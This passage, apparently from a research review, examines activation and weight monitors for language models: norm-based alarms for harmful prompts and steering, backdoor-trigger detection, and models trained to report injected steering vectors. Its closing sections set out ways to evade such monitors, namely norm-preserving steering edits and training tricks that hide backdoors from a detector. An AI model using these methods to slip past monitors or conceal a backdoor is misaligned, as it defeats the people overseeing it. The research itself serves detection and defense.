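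The detector would also be hard to use in practice, despite its high AUROC. In the base Qwen3.5 model, the average harmful prompt lies only 2.4 standard deviations from the safe mean, and the harmful prompts cluster tightly around that point, so an alarm set at three standard deviations would miss almost all of them. At a threshold that caught 90 per cent of harmful prompts, 92.8 per cent of the alarms were correct, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 7 per cent on safe prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, only about one alarm in 80 would be correct.

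The harmful prompts' angles cluster tightly, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 radians, compared with 0.27 for safe prompts in the Qwen3.5 models. Llorente-Saguer thinks the most likely reason is that the harmful prompts, which come from the AdvBench collection, share a narrow template and so end in nearly identical activations. The detector may therefore be responding to the template rather than the harm.

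Both models are also very small and come from the same developer. Llorente-Saguer chose the layer with the best AUROC on the evaluation prompts, which makes the results somewhat optimistic. The effect should be limited, because AUROC differed by less than 0.08 between each model's best and worst layers.

### False alarms from scale alone

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a clear example of magnitude causing false alarms, though it uses weight differences rather than activations. The method checks each token in the vocabulary without running the suspect model. It takes the vector that a layer of the trusted base model would normally read for that token, multiplies it by the suspect model's change in weights and measures the length of the result. It treats the token as suspicious if this length is much larger than the same measurement gives for a set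 of clean fine-tuned models.

The unadjusted method flagged two of six clean models because they were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. The lower rate makes weight changes smaller everywhere, which puts a model outside the range of the clean comparison set even if it has no backdoor. After Khilar rescaled every model's weight changes to the typical norm of a clean one, the false alarms disappeared, and the method still detected every backdoored model among the 50 suspects.

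The overall size of the change mostly reflected the training recipe, while the backdoor was visible in how the change was distributed over tokens. The study has few clean models, and its largest models have about half a billion parameters, but Zhong and Raghunathan's baseline failed in a similar way. In both cases, a single norm combined the effects of a suspicious cause and a harmless one.

### How much does steering change the norm?

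An edit perpendicular to the activation, with relative strength $s$, multiplies the norm by $\sqrt{1+s^2}$. The next table estimates how many such edits a norm alarm would catch if its threshold lets through 98 per cent of unedited activations. The estimates use the spreads in norm that Aparin and Gaintseva measured at the last prompt token, which were 8.0 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 52.7 per cent for Gemma-2-9B-it. They assume that norms are normally distributed and that the added vector has a fixed length.

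| Relative strength | Increase in an average norm | Edits caught in Llama | Edits caught in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edit) | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 4.4% | 6% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 11.8% | 26% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 41.4% | nearly 100% | 6% |

Steering in Llama 3.1 8B typically works best at a strength of about 0.5 to 0.7. In that range, the alarm would catch a substantial share of edits but miss many near 0.5. It would catch nearly all edits at a strength of 1, but those tend to ruin the text anyway. In Gemma, the alarm would be almost useless even at a strength of 1.

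Steering every token would give a monitor more evidence, because the monitor could average the norm over many tokens. If the tokens' norms varied independently, the average over 16 tokens would vary only a quarter as much as a single token's norm, and an increase of 4.4 per cent would stand out in Llama. But norms within one text probably vary together, since they depend on its topic and format, so averaging would help less than this.

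### Can a model detect its own steering?

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report whether someone had added a steering vector to their activations, and which concept it represented. Each vector was the activation for a prompt about a concept, such as London, minus the average for 152 neutral words. The researchers added it at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the model. Training covered 500 concepts and coefficients from 0.5 to 16.

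On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 per cent of the injections and named the right concept in 71.2 per cent of cases. Gemma 2 9B detected 90.8 per cent, and Llama 3 8B detected 43.3 per cent. No model raised a false alarm on unedited activations in the main test, but Gemma had false-alarm rates of 4 to 6 per cent in a separate test of different token positions. Without the training, the models detected at most 8.1 per cent. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also cite Lindsey (2025), an earlier study in which Anthropic's Claude models detected injected vectors unreliably.

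Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors were injected into Gemma to test whether it detects steering from the size of the edit alone. Gemma correctly rejected these 94 per cent of the time, so the length of the added vector is not enough to make this model report steering.

Gemma may have been able to use the size of an injected vector to detect it, but it had learned to ignore random vectors. An eighth of the detection training examples used random vectors of matched length, and the correct response to these was to report no injected concept. A model trained to report any disturbance might respond to both random and concept vectors.

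Adding vectors of equal length can produce activations with different norms, as can happen with random controls for ablation. A random vector of length 10 raises a norm of 50 to 51.0, but a concept vector of the same length with a cosine of 0.3 to the activation would raise it to 53.9. A stricter control would also match the concept vector's cosine.

Better evidence that direction is the cue comes from vectors that the researchers built in other ways, all scaled to the same length.

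| How the vector was built | Cosine with the training method's vector | Detected by Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages (training method) | 1.00 | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

Size still matters once the direction is right. Gemma detected no injections at a coefficient of 0.5, 56 per cent at 1 and 94 per cent at 2. Fonseca Rivera and Africa relate this to the best possible detector for a known vector $v$ under a simple Gaussian model, whose signal-to-noise ratio is

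$$\text{SNR} = \alpha\,\sqrt{v^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,v}.$$

The square root is the Mahalanobis length of the steering vector. With the standard deviations of 5 and 1 from the earlier example, an edit of length 5 has a ratio of 1 along the first coordinate and 5 along the second, so how easy an edit is to detect depends on both its size and its direction. The formula describes an ideal detector, so it doesn't explain why Gemma misses random vectors, which a detector built for those vectors could well find.

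Gemma's later layers turn different concept vectors towards a shared direction. The cosine between an injection's effect and this direction rises from about 0.2 at the injection layer to 0.75 at the last layer. When the researchers added the turned vectors directly at the last layer, Gemma reported an injection with probability 0.50, the same as with normal steering. With random noise of the same length, the probability was 0.31.

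Training for this kind of detection can make some models much worse at other tasks. Gemma's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 73.9 to 51.1 per cent. The trained models were also easier to steer towards wrong answers than the originals, so detecting an edit didn't help them resist it.

A separate detector can avoid changing how the model answers. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on for Qwen3-14B that becomes active only after the model has answered. As a preliminary check, they either added a fixed random vector to an activation or subtracted it, and tested whether the add-on could identify which they had done. It could, even though the visible text held no clue. The norm is almost no help in this task, because adding a vector nearly perpendicular to the activation gives almost the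 same norm as subtracting it, so the add-on must have used direction.

### Edits that keep the norm ordinary

None of these tests on language-model activations includes an input or edit chosen to keep the norm ordinary. Such edits are easy to make. Steering methods that rotate an activation leave its norm unchanged, so a norm-based alarm at the edited layer can't detect the edit. Later layers would respond to the new direction and might produce unusual norms, but nobody seems to have measured this.

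Plain addition can also preserve the norm. An edit of relative strength $s$ leaves the norm unchanged if its cosine with the activation is $-s/2$. At a strength of 0.5, the required cosine is $-0.25$, and the edit turns the activation by 29 degrees.

An attacker who can change only the text has to work harder to find a harmful prompt whose activations have an ordinary norm, though this may take no work where harmful prompts already have ordinary norms. Llorente-Saguer names prompts designed to have an ordinary angle as the obvious attack on LatentBiopsy, but has not tested any. The trained models in *Steering Awareness* also have a known gap, since Gemma almost never reported vectors built from principal components.

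The closest thing to a test of such an attack is Khilar's work on weights. One version of the method used a norm threshold to skip layers that training had barely changed in the suspect model. To simulate an attacker, Khilar left the early layers untrained and filled them with changes scaled to the norm of a clean model. These layers passed the threshold, and the method identified the trigger in none of the eight models, down from six, while the backdoors worked as well as before.

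The method could also be evaded when it used direction. In a further attack, Khilar added the method's measurement of the trigger to the training objective as a penalty. The method then failed to identify the trigger in either of the two backdoors tested, and both backdoors still worked every time.
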